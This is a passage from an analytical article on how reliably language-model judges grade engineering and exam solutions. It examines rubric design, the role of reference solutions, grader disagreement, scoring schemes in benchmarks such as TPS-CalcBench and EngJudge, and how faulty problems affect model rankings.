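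The percentages depend on how much the answers differ. If the three answers in the example had been only a point apart, so that A gave 7, 6 and 5 and B gave 6, 5 and 4, the judges' share would rise from 5% to 33%, although A would still be one point more generous. Lin found this effect in six questions that came without published marking criteria. The intraclass correlation, which is the answers' share of the variance when each judge grades once, was 0.466 for these questions and at least 0.94 for the others. It was low because the answers had all received similar scores; the judges' scores for the same answer were no further apart than on most of the other questions. Variation between questions raises the answers' share in the overall split. The 144 answers come from 24 questions, so the 95.6% includes differences between questions on which every model did well and questions on which every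 model did badly.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation doesn't use the correct marks. Suppose the answer that got 3 and 2 took a valid alternative route and deserved 9, but both judges failed to recognise this. The split would still be 95% and 5%. Repeating the grading would not reveal the mistake either, as with the consistently biased judges that Norman and colleagues found.

Lin included the blank sheet and the official answers because "judges can agree and all be wrong". The blank sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. But these are the easiest cases, and a judge that recognises an empty page or a copy of the official answer may still be unable to tell whether half a derivation deserves 4 points or 7. No person marked any of the answers, so the 0.2% is not evidence that the gap between GPT-4 and the EPFL staff has closed.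 Newer models may well have closed it, but showing that would require human marks.

### Changing the rubric

In *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025) marked students and models with the same rubric. On a first-year statics exam, 705 students averaged 75%. A version of ChatGPT customised with instructions and examples on matters such as sign conventions scored 82%, in the top 36% of the class. On a second, similar exam it scored 86%, while seven students averaged 81%. Its score fell to 50% when the researchers supplied the second exam as images instead of text.

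A common rubric makes scores comparable only if everyone sits the exam under the same conditions. The researchers gave the customised model the first exam and its marking rubric to help it with the second, but they don't make clear whether it also had them when it sat the first. If so, it could use a marking scheme that the students didn't have. The model certainly had this help when it scored 86% on the second exam, and seven students are too few for a reliable comparison anyway. The paper also gives no figure for grader agreement.

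The rubric gave credit for identifying and reproducing key principles, whether the solver understood them or had matched a familiar pattern. That is reasonable, since a marker sees only what is on the page. But Hope and colleagues also write that the customised model rarely produced a fully accurate solution, so much of its 82% was presumably partial credit. Scoring only the final answers could have put the model well below the students, depending on how many of them also relied on partial credit.

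One of their practice problems, which they gave to two standard models, shows how the rubric can determine which of two solutions looks better. A beam 6 m long rests on a roller at A, 2 m from its left end, and on a pin at B, at its right end. A load of 20 kN per metre covers the overhang to the left of A. The solver must find the reactions at the supports and the internal forces at C, halfway between A and B.

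The load totals 40 kN and acts 1 m to the left of A, so the beam would tip about A if B did not hold it down. Balancing moments about A gives a downward force of 40 × 1/4 = 10 kN at B, so A must push up with 50 kN. The shear force at C is the net upward force on everything to its left, 50 − 40 = 10 kN.

GPT-4o reported upward reactions of 10 kN at A and 30 kN at B, both wrong, but gave the correct shear force of 10 kN. Hope and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, saying the model followed the correct process despite the wrong reactions. But the correct process applied to those reactions gives 10 − 40 = −30 kN. o1-preview reported reactions of 30 kN at A and 10 kN at B and a shear force of −10 kN, which is wrong but follows from its wrong reaction at A, because 30 − 40 = −10. On this step, a rubric that awards a point for the correct value therefore favours GPT-4o, while one that allows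 for error carried forward favours o1-preview.

Chen, Chow and colleagues (*Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, 2026) rewrote the rubric using students' answers to weekly electrical engineering exercises at the University of Melbourne. Two of the researchers had marked these exercises as teachers, and complained that the marking schemes were often too rigid and sometimes built around one solution. When a student used a different valid method, these two had to rely on instinct.

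Their new rubric turned descriptions of good and bad work into 71 yes/no questions with fixed marks, covering 15 exercise questions. The two researchers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each applied the rubric independently to 50 submissions, ten for each of five exercises. Software converted the submissions into typed mathematics and people checked the result, so Claude did not have to read handwriting.

The two researchers gave the same verdict 83% of the time. They then discussed their differences, agreed on a correct verdict for each question, and scored each grader's verdicts against these. The experienced teacher's original verdicts were 93.8% accurate, and the first-time teacher's were 86.8% accurate. Claude's accuracy was 92.5%.

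These figures imply that the researchers sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict. When two people disagree on a yes/no question, one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 17 questions in a hundred produces 17 wrong verdicts. Together the researchers gave 6.2 + 13.2 = 19.4 wrong verdicts per hundred questions. The other 2.4 must come from questions that both got wrong, at two wrong verdicts per question, so on roughly one question in a hundred they made the same mistake and later corrected it. Some of the final verdicts were wrong too, since Claude turned out to be right in a few cases that the researchers had counted against it.

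A yes/no question can still leave room for judgement. One exercise asks whether the system y[n+1] + 3y[n] = v[n] is linear, where v is the input and y the output. The rubric has one mark for each of five questions:

- Does the student identify the system as linear?
- Does the student prove additivity (adding two solutions of the equation gives another solution)?
- Does the student prove homogeneity (multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution)?
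- Does the student take two solutions and prove that their linear combination is also a solution?
- Is the notation free of errors?

A student who proves additivity and homogeneity separately has proved that the system is linear, but may never have written down a linear combination, which is α times one solution plus β times another. In the example that Chen and colleagues publish, Claude awarded the fourth mark, for the linear combination, on the grounds that the additivity proof covered it. Strictly, that proof covers only α = β = 1. A literal grader would take off the mark, even though the step follows immediately from additivity and homogeneity together. A student who proves the general case in one line has also proved both properties, but could lose two marks for not naming them.

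Chen and colleagues believe that yes/no questions were crucial to Claude's accuracy. They didn't have Claude mark the same answers with the original rubric, so their study can't show this. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested that kind of change on tasks that included essays and biology questions. A judge with a single overall rubric came closest to the expert scores, with an error 9 to 25 percentage points below that of the baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. The result may not carry over to engineering, where a grader can often check one coefficient without reading the rest of the solution. But it is a good reason to test a finer rubric against a coarser one before adopting the finer one.

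### Taking away the reference solution

*Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Perš, Muhovič and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the University of Ljubljana that grades scans of students' handwritten work. The lecturer supplies a handwritten reference solution and a short list of rules. Under one rule, the judge marks a circuit sketch by how the components connect and ignores their orientation.

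A model first turns the reference solution into a text summary. Next, a model checks which questions the student answered, because in earlier trials a model occasionally invented an answer where the page was blank. Three independent runs then grade each question, and a supervising model merges their results into one report. The report has a fixed format, so ordinary software can check that the points add up.

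The researchers developed the system on one course, stopped changing it after nine weeks, and tested it on one quiz from another course, industrial electronics. The quiz had three questions about voltage dividers and batteries connected in parallel. The system's grades differed from the lecturer's by an average of 7.8 points out of 100 with GPT-5.2 and 7.9 with Gemini 3 Pro. Neither model was noticeably more generous or harsher than the lecturer overall. But for about one student in six, the three grading runs gave total scores at least 40 points apart, which the researchers treat as a reason for human review.

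They then repeated the grading with only an image of the reference solution, and again with no reference solution at all.

| Reference solution | GPT-5.2: mean absolute error | GPT-5.2: average excess over lecturer | Gemini 3 Pro: mean absolute error | Gemini 3 Pro: average excess over lecturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text summary | 7.8 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| Image only | 8.1 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
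| None | 10.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

Without the reference solution, both models gave too many points. Gemini 3 Pro's mean absolute error rose only from 7.9 to 8.6, but its errors became mostly overestimates. With the reference solution summary, marks that were too high and marks that were too low nearly cancelled out. Without it, about 8.3 of the 8.6 points of error came from marks that were too high. A student whom the lecturer gave 45 would typically have received about 53, and would have passed at a threshold of 50.

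This was one quiz in a class of about 15 students, and the lecturer was the only human marker, so we don't know whether a colleague would have come closer to the lecturer's marks than the models did. The over-grading is more convincing than the 8-point error because it appeared in both models and all three repetitions, and Lin found similar over-grading with answers written by models.

In Lin's title, "rubric" means the official answer and the marking criteria together. To separate their effects, Lin had the judges mark twelve of the questions again, first without the criteria and then without the official answers as well. Removing the criteria barely changed the intraclass correlation, which went from 0.880 to 0.888. Removing the official answers too lowered it to 0.628 and raised the scores by 7.4 points on a 100-point scale, which is between the Ljubljana figures of 6.4 and 8.0.

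An engineering benchmark may need criteria even if it has reference solutions. Of the twelve questions, one is in mathematics, one is in chemistry and none are in physics. Most are in geography, civics and languages. An official answer to a short geography question may contain everything a marker needs, but a single reference solution to the MIT ruler problem contains only one of several acceptable buckling loads, and a judge given only that solution could reject the others.

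Removing the official answers also affected some questions more than others. On the mathematics question and one of the civics questions, the judges still separated good answers from bad ones as clearly as before. Lin's explanation is that they could work out the answer themselves. On questions where they could not, the spread of the scores shrank to about a third of its previous size.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had already found this pattern in business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with answers, and experts graded 1,200 model answers to these questions and to others from an older benchmark. Without a reference answer, model judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges an expert-written answer largely solved the problem.

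A judge without a reference solution is least reliable on the problems that are hardest for it, and a reference solution helps only if it is correct. If the judge also shares the solver's misconceptions, for example about radiation in the apple problem, it will tend to mark the solver's mistakes as correct. Stronger models should be better judges because they can solve more problems, but a model can solve a problem one way without being able to identify which other assumptions an expert would accept.

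### Why graders disagree

Chen and colleagues sorted the disagreements between their two human graders and found that 73% came from different interpretations and 27% from mistakes, such as misreading an answer. On one proof question, the two graders gave identical marks to seven of ten students. Their marks for the other three were 5 and 3, 1 and 4, and 4 and 2. Neither grader was consistently stricter, so a fixed correction to one grader's marks would not have helped.

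They also sorted the cases in which Claude's verdict differed from the agreed one. Their percentages correspond to 53 cases out of about 710. Together with the EPFL and Ljubljana studies, this gives a fairly detailed list of causes, apart from a missing reference solution:

- Graders differ on how much is enough. One of the Melbourne researchers would accept a partly correct step as meeting a criterion and the other would not.
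- They differ on conventions. A student defined a periodic signal by x(t) = x(t − T) instead of the more usual x(t) = x(t + T). The two mean the same thing, but Claude counted the student's version as a notation error and the researcher did not. Differences of interpretation made up 49% of Claude's cases.
- They overlook things. Claude missed a minus sign in a coefficient, for example. Oversights made up 23%.
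- They don't recognise a valid alternative route. The yes/no questions followed the method from the lectures, and Claude answered "no" when a student had reasoned correctly in another way. This happened in 13% of the cases.
- They don't accept an equivalent form. A student wrote a coefficient as 0.25∠−90°, a complex number of size 0.25 at an angle of −90 degrees. Claude stated that this was equal to the required −j/4 and marked it wrong anyway. Such cases made up 7.5%.
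- They use the scale differently. Of the model answers that the EPFL staff graded as wrong, GPT-4 called 74% "mostly incorrect". Borges and colleagues suspect that training models to be harmless makes them reluctant to give the lowest grade.
- They can't read the work. The Melbourne researchers described poor handwriting as a significant barrier to accurate marking.

The remaining 7.5% of Claude's cases were the ones in which Claude was right and the agreed verdict was wrong.

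Algebra software can check whether two expressions are equal, and a second grader will catch many oversights. The two researchers valued Claude mainly as a second reviewer that noticed small errors. Differences of interpretation are harder to resolve and need a decision from the people who wrote the rubric, preferably after they have marked a few answers and compared their marking.

Valid alternative methods are harder to handle, because whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate them. When a student's method was very different from the expected one, the Melbourne researchers could not apply their marking questions and had to mark the answer without them. Those exercises covered methods the students had just learned in lectures, so a problem that leaves the choice of physical model to the solver is likely to produce more such answers.

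## Separate scores for answer and reasoning in thermal-protection calculations

Choosing the equation is often the hard part in high-speed aerodynamics, unlike in the Melbourne exercises. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tested language models on 420 calculations about hypersonic vehicles, which fly at around five times the speed of sound or faster. These vehicles get so hot that they need a thermal protection system to insulate their interiors. According to NASA's *Thermal Protection Materials Branch*, the surface of the protective material typically melts or vaporizes.

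The problems come from a graduate textbook, John Anderson's *Hypersonic and High-Temperature Gas Dynamics*. An engineer can solve all of them with formulas, without a simulation. The easiest 170 need a single formula, and the hardest 50 need repeated or coupled calculations. Zheng and colleagues give each solution one score for its final answer and another for its reasoning. They worry about heating estimates that look reasonable but come from a formula that doesn't apply, because a designer who trusts such an estimate could leave too little margin in the heat shield.

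### How the wrong formula gives a plausible number

The Mach number M of a flow is its speed divided by the speed of sound. Many formulas hold only in one flow regime, a range of speeds and temperatures in which the air behaves in a particular way. For example, the standard shock-wave formulas use a constant γ, the ratio of air's two specific heats. NASA gives its value as 1.4 at low speeds. In hypersonic flow, the air is hot enough for its molecules to vibrate, which absorbs energy and changes γ.

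Suppose that a blunt nose flies at Mach 8 through air at 226.5 K, the conditions in the benchmark's sample problem. A shock wave stands in front of the nose. With γ = 1.4, the pressure rises across the shock by a factor of

1 + 2γ(M² − 1)/(γ + 1) = 74.5,

and the matching formula for temperature gives about 3,030 K. Adding NASA's formula for the vibration to the same balances of mass, momentum and energy gives a pressure ratio of 77.0 and a temperature of about 2,650 K. The simple formulas are therefore 3% too low on pressure and 14% too high on temperature. The momentum of the oncoming air largely fixes the pressure, whatever the molecules do with the energy, while the temperature depends directly on how they store it. Neither of the two wrong numbers looks wrong.

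The choice of formula can also change a design. *Hypersonic Aerodynamics* (Mason, 2016) compares two rules for the pressure on a surface at an angle θ to the flow. Linear theory, for lower supersonic speeds, makes the pressure proportional to θ/√(M² − 1), where M is the Mach number. Newton's rule, for hypersonic speeds, treats the air as a stream of particles and makes the pressure proportional to sin²θ, without a Mach number term.

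Mason applies linear theory and Newton's rule to the tail of the X-15, a rocket plane that reached Mach 6.7. The sides of a wedge-shaped tail each make an angle θ with its centre line. When the aircraft swings off course by an angle β, one side meets the air at θ + β and the other at θ − β. Under linear theory, the restoring force is proportional to (θ + β) − (θ − β) = 2β, so a wedge works no better than a flat tail. Under Newton's rule, the force is proportional to sin²(θ + β) − sin²(θ − β) = sin 2θ sin 2β, which is zero for a flat tail and grows as the wedge gets thicker. Experiments confirmed the result from Newton's rule, and the X-15 flew with a wedge-shaped tail.

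A grader can't tell whether a formula is suitable just by comparing the Mach number with the formula's usual range. In Mason's examples, a modified version of Newton's rule matches wind-tunnel measurements on a blunt nose even at Mach 1.9, but is much less accurate for cones between Mach 4 and Mach 10.

### The two scores

The answer score depends on the relative error, which is the difference between the answer and the reference value, divided by the reference value. An error below 1% scores 1.0, below 10% scores 0.7, below 50% scores 0.3, and anything larger scores 0. If a problem asks for several quantities, the score is a weighted average. A solver who used γ = 1.4 in the shock example would get 0.7 for the pressure and 0.3 for the temperature, or 0.5 overall with equal weights. Units get a separate yes/no mark that doesn't affect the score.

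These bands are more lenient than a single tolerance. For the cantilever, whose reference value is 12.5 mm, an answer of 13 mm would score 0.7. But an answer of 13.9 mm, which correctly includes the bar's own weight, would score only 0.3, and the solver who swapped width and height would still get 1.0.

The process score comes from a model judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which receives the problem, the reference solution, the solution to be marked and a rubric with examples. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of eight criteria. Zheng and colleagues chose the criteria by asking what a senior engineer would check in a junior colleague's work.

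| Criterion | What the judge looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Formula selection | the right governing equations | 0.20 |
| Parameter identification | all given values read and used correctly | 0.15 |
| Unit consistency | one consistent system of units | 0.15 |
| Calculation accuracy | correct arithmetic and algebra | 0.15 |
| Physical plausibility | physically reasonable values throughout | 0.10 |
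| Result interpretation | an explanation of what the result means | 0.10 |
| Presentation clarity | a logical, readable layout | 0.10 |
| Assumption justification | key assumptions stated and defended | 0.05 |

With weights w and criterion scores s, the total out of 100 is

100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈)/2.

### Eighty points for the wrong equation

A solution that uses the wrong governing equation but is otherwise perfect scores 0 on formula selection and 2 on each of the other seven criteria. Those seven weights add up to 0.80, so the solution earns 80 points out of 100. A solution with the right equation and flawless calculations, but no interpretation and a messy layout, also earns 80.

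Zheng and colleagues gave formula selection the largest weight because a wrong governing equation is "not patchable", meaning that careful arithmetic afterwards can't make the result right. But when the points are summed, the error removes only 20 points and leaves the other 80 available. Raising the weight would create another problem. Formula selection would need a weight above 0.30 to bring this solution below a pass threshold of 70, and a solver who wrote down the right equation and got everything else wrong would then get more than 30 points.

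Other rubrics cap the total score instead. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of software changes, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) add up weighted points but let the expert who writes a task mark some criteria as essential. If a solution fails an essential criterion, its score is capped, for example at 60%, and if it fails a stricter kind of check, it scores zero. They added the cap because a change that lacked an essential property could otherwise earn a high total by meeting the other criteria. With a cap of 60, the solution with the wrong equation would fail at a threshold of 70. Some rubrics multiply penalties, which also stops good marks elsewhere from making up for a serious error.

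A cap makes the judge's verdict on the formula matter more. If the judge wrongly rejects a valid formula in an otherwise perfect solution, the solver loses 40 points instead of 20. Some evidence also suggests that the method of combining points matters less than the criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how the scores were weighted and grouped, and found no consistent improvement. But its experiments compared different ways of averaging, and a cap is useful when an average would hide a fatal error.

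A summed score can also rise because a model has been taught what the rubric rewards. Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a seven-step procedure that closely followed their criteria, with steps for checking plausibility and interpreting the result. Its average for assumptions rose from 0.92 to 1.61 out of 2, while its average for formula selection rose only from 1.62 to 1.64. The total rose by 7.2 points. To gain that much from formula selection alone, the model would have needed to go from no marks to full marks on more than a third of the problems. Stated assumptions help an engineer who has to check the work, but a higher total doesn't show whether the model explained its work better or got more of the physics right.

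The judge can be much harsher than the 80-point calculation suggests. One problem requires a proof that at very high Mach numbers the pressure, lift and drag coefficients no longer depend on the Mach number. GPT-5.2 started from linear theory and replaced the coordinate y with y√(M² − 1). This removed the Mach number from the flow equation, and the model concluded that the pressure coefficient doesn't depend on it. The judge gave no points for formula selection, because linear theory breaks down in hypersonic flow.

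The proof also fails under its own assumptions. Stretching the coordinate only moves the Mach number into that coordinate. Converting back gives the linear formula with √(M² − 1) in the denominator, so the pressure coefficient shrinks towards zero as M increases instead of settling at a fixed value. The proof still states the conclusion the problem asked for, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a grader who looked only at the conclusion would accept it.

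This solution scored 20. According to the paper, its arithmetic earned high marks. Full marks for arithmetic would account for 15 of the 20 points, so the judge must have taken off points under most of the other criteria too. The score depends on how the judge treats an error carried forward into later steps. A judge that checks whether the solver used the chosen equation consistently will give something close to 80, while one that checks whether each step helps to solve the actual problem will give far less. The published criteria allow both readings.

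Some totals also probably don't come from the formula. The judge's output was cut off for 160 of GPT-5.2's 400 marked solutions and 90 of Gemini 3 Flash's 410, leaving only an overall score. Gemini 3 Flash's published averages on the eight criteria give a total of 59. Even if all 90 of its cut-off cases had scored zero, its overall average would be about 46, but the paper reports 42. The most likely explanation is that some totals are the judge's overall impression, which need not follow the weights.

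### One expert and 62 solutions

To check the judge, an expert scored 62 solutions on all eight criteria. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats a 2 against a 0 as a worse disagreement than a 2 against a 1. They also reported how far the judge's average score was above or below the expert's on the 0-to-2 scale.

| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Judge minus expert |
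|---|---|---|
| Parameter identification | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Unit consistency | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Formula selection | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| Presentation clarity | 0.76 | +0.04 |
| Result interpretation | 0.74 | +0.09 |
| Assumption justification | 0.72 | +0.06 |
| Calculation accuracy | 0.71 | +0.08 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.68 | +0.11 |

Agreement was best where the judge could compare the solution with the problem statement and worst where it had to assess whether values were reasonable. The judge was also most lenient on plausibility. These differences are small on average, and under the formula they add about 1.6 points to a typical total, less than the error of 3 to 5 points that Zheng and colleagues allow for.

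An earlier trial had gone much worse, with the judge averaging 92 points and the expert 65 on three solutions. Zheng and colleagues credit better examples and a more structured prompt for the improvement, although three solutions are too few to measure it. They also report one of the expert's averages in that trial as 2.22, which is above the scale's maximum of 2.

Even in the larger sample, the judge and the expert were two points apart on at least one criterion in 7 of the 62 solutions, meaning one gave full marks where the other gave none. A third reviewer settled those seven, but nobody did the same for solutions outside the sample. At the same rate, about 47 of a model's 420 solutions would contain such a disagreement, though with a sample this small the true number could be between about 20 and 90.

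The judge and the expert ranked the six models in the sample in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours, giving a rank correlation of 0.94. However, the sample has only about ten solutions per model, so it provides little evidence about models with similar scores.

One expert's marks can't show how much two experts would have disagreed. The judge's kappa of 0.68 on plausibility is about as good as a colleague's marking if two experts would reach 0.70 with each other, but the judge is a poor substitute if they would reach 0.90. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about model judges in general.

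Their test for replacing people with a model needs at least three human marks for each item. It repeatedly swaps one of the three for the model's mark and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes an earlier test that also needs at least three people, each marking 50 to 100 examples. The 62 solutions would be enough for that, so only two more experts are needed. At five minutes per answer, as the EPFL staff needed, the two experts' marking would take about ten hours in total, or perhaps twice that with eight criteria to score.

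### How often a right answer had a low process score

Zheng and colleagues sorted the marked solutions into four groups. They counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the reference value, and the reasoning as sound if the process score was at least 70. The last column below shows the share of right answers with process scores below 70.

| Model | Right answer, process score 70 or more | Right answer, process score below 70 | Low-scoring share of right answers |
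|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 12.6% | 16% |
| GLM-5 | 62.1% | 14.3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.9% | 13.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.7% | 11.9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.3% | 9.5% | 40% |

The problem looks about equally common in every model when counted as a share of all solutions. The last column matters more to someone who has just received a plausible answer, and by that measure the weakest model is far less trustworthy than the best. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparing the two ways of counting.

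The threshold of 70 makes these figures hard to interpret. Under the formula, a solution whose only fault is the wrong equation scores 80 and counts as sound. If it also stated no assumptions and got half marks for plausibility, it would score exactly 70 and still count as sound. Yet a correct but terse solution can fall below 70 by losing points for interpretation, assumptions, layout and units. Zheng and colleagues describe the low-scoring group as "wrong/opaque reasoning", but an engineer would want to know which. A count of right answers that scored zero for formula selection would have been more informative.

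*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists some of the ways a small model reached right answers in mathematics through wrong reasoning. In one, the model applies a rule without checking its conditions, and the result happens to hold anyway. The shock pressure that is only 3% off is a similar case in engineering. In another, the error doesn't affect the quantity asked for, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem asks only for the absolute value.

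Between 6% and 12% of each model's solutions had a wrong answer despite a process score of at least 70, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to minor slips. The two scores are strongly related in their data, although they call them independent. GPT-5.2's process score was high for 84% of its right answers and 33% of its wrong ones. This is partly because the rubric gives points for correct arithmetic. The process score adds information to the answer score, but a wrong answer is still a good reason to suspect the reasoning.

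Scores for individual criteria are more useful for finding out what went wrong. When Zheng and colleagues let GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 use a computer program for arithmetic, their totals rose by only 2.1 and 2.7 points, and formula selection did not improve. A one-page sheet of 20 common formulas raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's total by 5.0 points. The model's main weakness was evidently in choosing the right equation, and the answer score alone could not have shown this.

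### Faulty problems and model rankings

Software extracted 4,560 passages from the textbook, of which the 420 problems remained after screening. Many of the passages weren't problems. In others, scanning had turned a β into a 3, or the list of given values consisted of equation numbers. Human reviewers rejected 770 of the 1,930 candidates that reached them, and about a fifth of those rejections were because the reference solution was wrong.

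Zheng and colleagues also ran the models on a less carefully checked set of 810 problems. All six models for which they report the comparison scored 1.6 to 6.6 points higher on the smaller, cleaner set. The two models they examined in detail gained most on the cleaner set in reading the given values and keeping units consistent, as one would expect if some problems in the larger set had missing or garbled data.

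Other audits have found the same effect on scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), removing suspect tasks raised the average score on all five benchmarks checked. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-language model, discarded 18% of the questions in a medical benchmark, and scores rose by 9 points on average.

The effect of faulty problems on rankings is less clear. GPT-5.2 came first on both of Zheng and colleagues' sets, but GPT-5.1 moved from fourth on the larger set to second on the smaller one, and GLM-5 dropped from second to third. If the 420 problems are a subset of the 810, the averages imply that GLM-5 led GPT-5.1 by about 8 points on the discarded problems and trailed it by about 2 on the rest. GLM-5 may have been better at guessing the intended meaning of faulty problems. In the *Jais 3* audit, by contrast, the rankings stayed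 essentially the same.

Removing almost half the problems could reorder closely matched models even if none of the problems were faulty. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. When badly written questions were dropped, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. When the same number of questions were dropped at random, each model moved only one place. The bad questions therefore affected the ranking, but chance alone would have produced part of the change. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their results with random removal.

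The swap between second and third place is fragile for another reason. On the cleaner set, GPT-5.1 averaged 82.2 and GLM-5 averaged 80.0, a gap smaller than the 3 to 5 points of error that the researchers allow for the judge. They expect rankings to be more reliable than individual scores, which is reasonable if the judge is equally lenient with every model. But the judge scored all 420 of GLM-5's solutions and only 340 of GPT-5.1's. If the 80 missing solutions had averaged less than about 71 points, GLM-5 would have kept second place.

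## How partial-credit rules change the score

Zheng and colleagues add up weighted points, so a solution with the wrong equation can still score 80 out of 100. The grader EngJudge multiplies instead, so an error in one part of a solution also lowers the score of the parts that depend on it. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues introduced EngJudge in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), along with EngVQA, a benchmark of 696 problems with diagrams from five engineering subjects. They tested vision-language models (VLMs), which read images as well as text.

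### Eight stages, penalties and caps

The model has to write its solution in eight labeled stages: problem characterization, assumptions, visual interpretation (what the diagram shows), equation selection, logical reasoning, algebraic accuracy, physical interpretation and final answer. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, marks each stage in a separate call, using the reference solution and a rubric for that stage. Each stage starts with 10 points, and the judge deducts points for each error.

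| Severity | Points lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 | a small rounding difference |
| Moderate | 4 | a unit conversion error |
| Major | 7 | an equation used outside its valid range |
| Critical | 10 | a fundamentally wrong governing equation |

Some fatal errors also cap the stage's score. The cap is 4 for an invalid physical model or boundary condition, and 2 for an equation whose units don't match. For a wrong governing equation, the paper's table of caps gives 3, but the main text and the judge's prompt for equation selection give 0. The judge works from the prompt, so it presumably applied 0.

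A final answer within 5% of the reference value loses no points, one between 5% and 10% away loses 4, and one further away loses 7. For the cantilever, 13 mm would get full marks. The defensible answer of 13.9 mm, which includes the bar's own weight, is 11% away and would get 3 out of 10.

EngJudge averages the stage scores, subtracts 2 points for each missing stage, and then applies three checks to the whole solution. The first two penalize solutions that omit something the problem requested or are too wordy. Each removes 40% of the total for a moderate lapse and 50%, the maximum, for a major one. The third removes 10% if a result is physically impossible. These proportions are odd, because a solution that spends a whole paragraph explaining a simple algebraic step is moderately wordy and loses 40% of its total, while one that gives a negative absolute temperature loses 10%, plus at least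 8 of the 10 points for the final answer, which are worth one point in the average.

### How errors multiply

Before averaging, EngJudge adjusts each stage for the stages it depends on. If Y is the stage's own score, its adjusted score S is

S = Y × (average adjusted score of the stages it depends on)/10.

In a chain of four stages, each depending only on the one before, a stage with one minor error scores 8 on its own. If every stage has one such error, the first scores 8, the second scores 8 × 0.8 = 6.4, the third scores 8 × 0.64 = 5.1, and the fourth scores 8 × 0.512 = 4.1. The average drops from 8 to 5.9.

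The position of an error also affects the score. If an otherwise faultless solution has a major error in the first stage, all four stages get 3, and so does the solution. If the error is in the last stage instead, the stages get 10, 10, 10 and 3, which average 8.25. If each stage were scored independently, the average would be 8.25 in both cases.

EngJudge has eight stages, and a stage can depend on more than one other. Algebraic accuracy, for example, depends on both equation selection and logical reasoning. If one of these scores 0 and the other 10, correct algebra earns half its points.

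### Should a later step pay for an earlier error?

Exam boards usually give credit for later steps done correctly using an earlier wrong result. SQA's *2025 Engineering Science Higher Question Paper Finalised Marking Instructions* (2025) include a five-mark question on the change in length of a 2.7 m metal member under a 42 kN load. The cross-section is made up of two rectangles with a total area of 584 mm². Dividing the load by the area gives a stress of 71.9 N/mm², dividing the stress by Young's modulus (196,000 N/mm²) gives the strain, and multiplying the strain by the length gives a change of 0.99 mm. Students get one mark each for the area, stress, strain and change in length, and one for looking up Young's modulus.

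Suppose a candidate counts only one rectangle, with an area of 300 mm², and does everything else correctly. The stress comes out at 140 N/mm² and the change in length at 1.93 mm. The candidate loses the mark for the area and gets four out of five.

EngJudge's rule can be applied here by treating the four calculated quantities as a chain of stages. If the wrong area is a major error, it scores 3, and the stress and strain also score 3 each, though they are correctly calculated from it. The final answer is 95% too high, so it earns 3 points on its own, which a multiplier of 0.3 reduces to 0.9. The four scores average 2.5 out of 10, whereas SQA awards 80% of the marks.

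The last stage loses points twice for the same mistake. It loses 7 points because the number is wrong, and then 70% of the remainder because the area is wrong, although the number is wrong only because of the area. Wasiq and colleagues say that they left out some links between stages to avoid penalising an error twice. But they justify the remaining links partly by showing that errors in the linked stages tend to occur together. In their pilot study, wrong equations and arithmetic errors had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.75. If the judge already marks the algebra down when the equation is wrong, multiplying the scores counts the error again. The judge probably does this, because it is prompted to check whether the algebra follows the derivation in the reference solution.

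There is a good case for reducing credit for later steps when an earlier error is serious. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that applies a valid theorem to a wrongly defined graph. The correct grade was 0, because a result about the wrong graph doesn't help solve the problem. Ordinary model judges missed this because they added up credit for each rubric item separately. They made the same mistake consistently, so a majority vote among them didn't help.

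In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a student simplified a function wrongly and then analysed the wrong function. The model judge identified the mistake but gave so much credit for the later work that its score was 9 points above the expert's. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a wrong substitution as a numerical slip and gave 4 out of 5, while the human marker gave 1 because they thought it invalidated the rest of the calculation.

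Harsh rules can give partly correct work too little credit. The automatic grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) sometimes withheld credit for several checkpoints because of one conceptual error, then took a general deduction for the same error, so proofs with substantial progress scored 0 out of 7. Even a mislabelled point could lead it to treat a long series of later steps as unproven.

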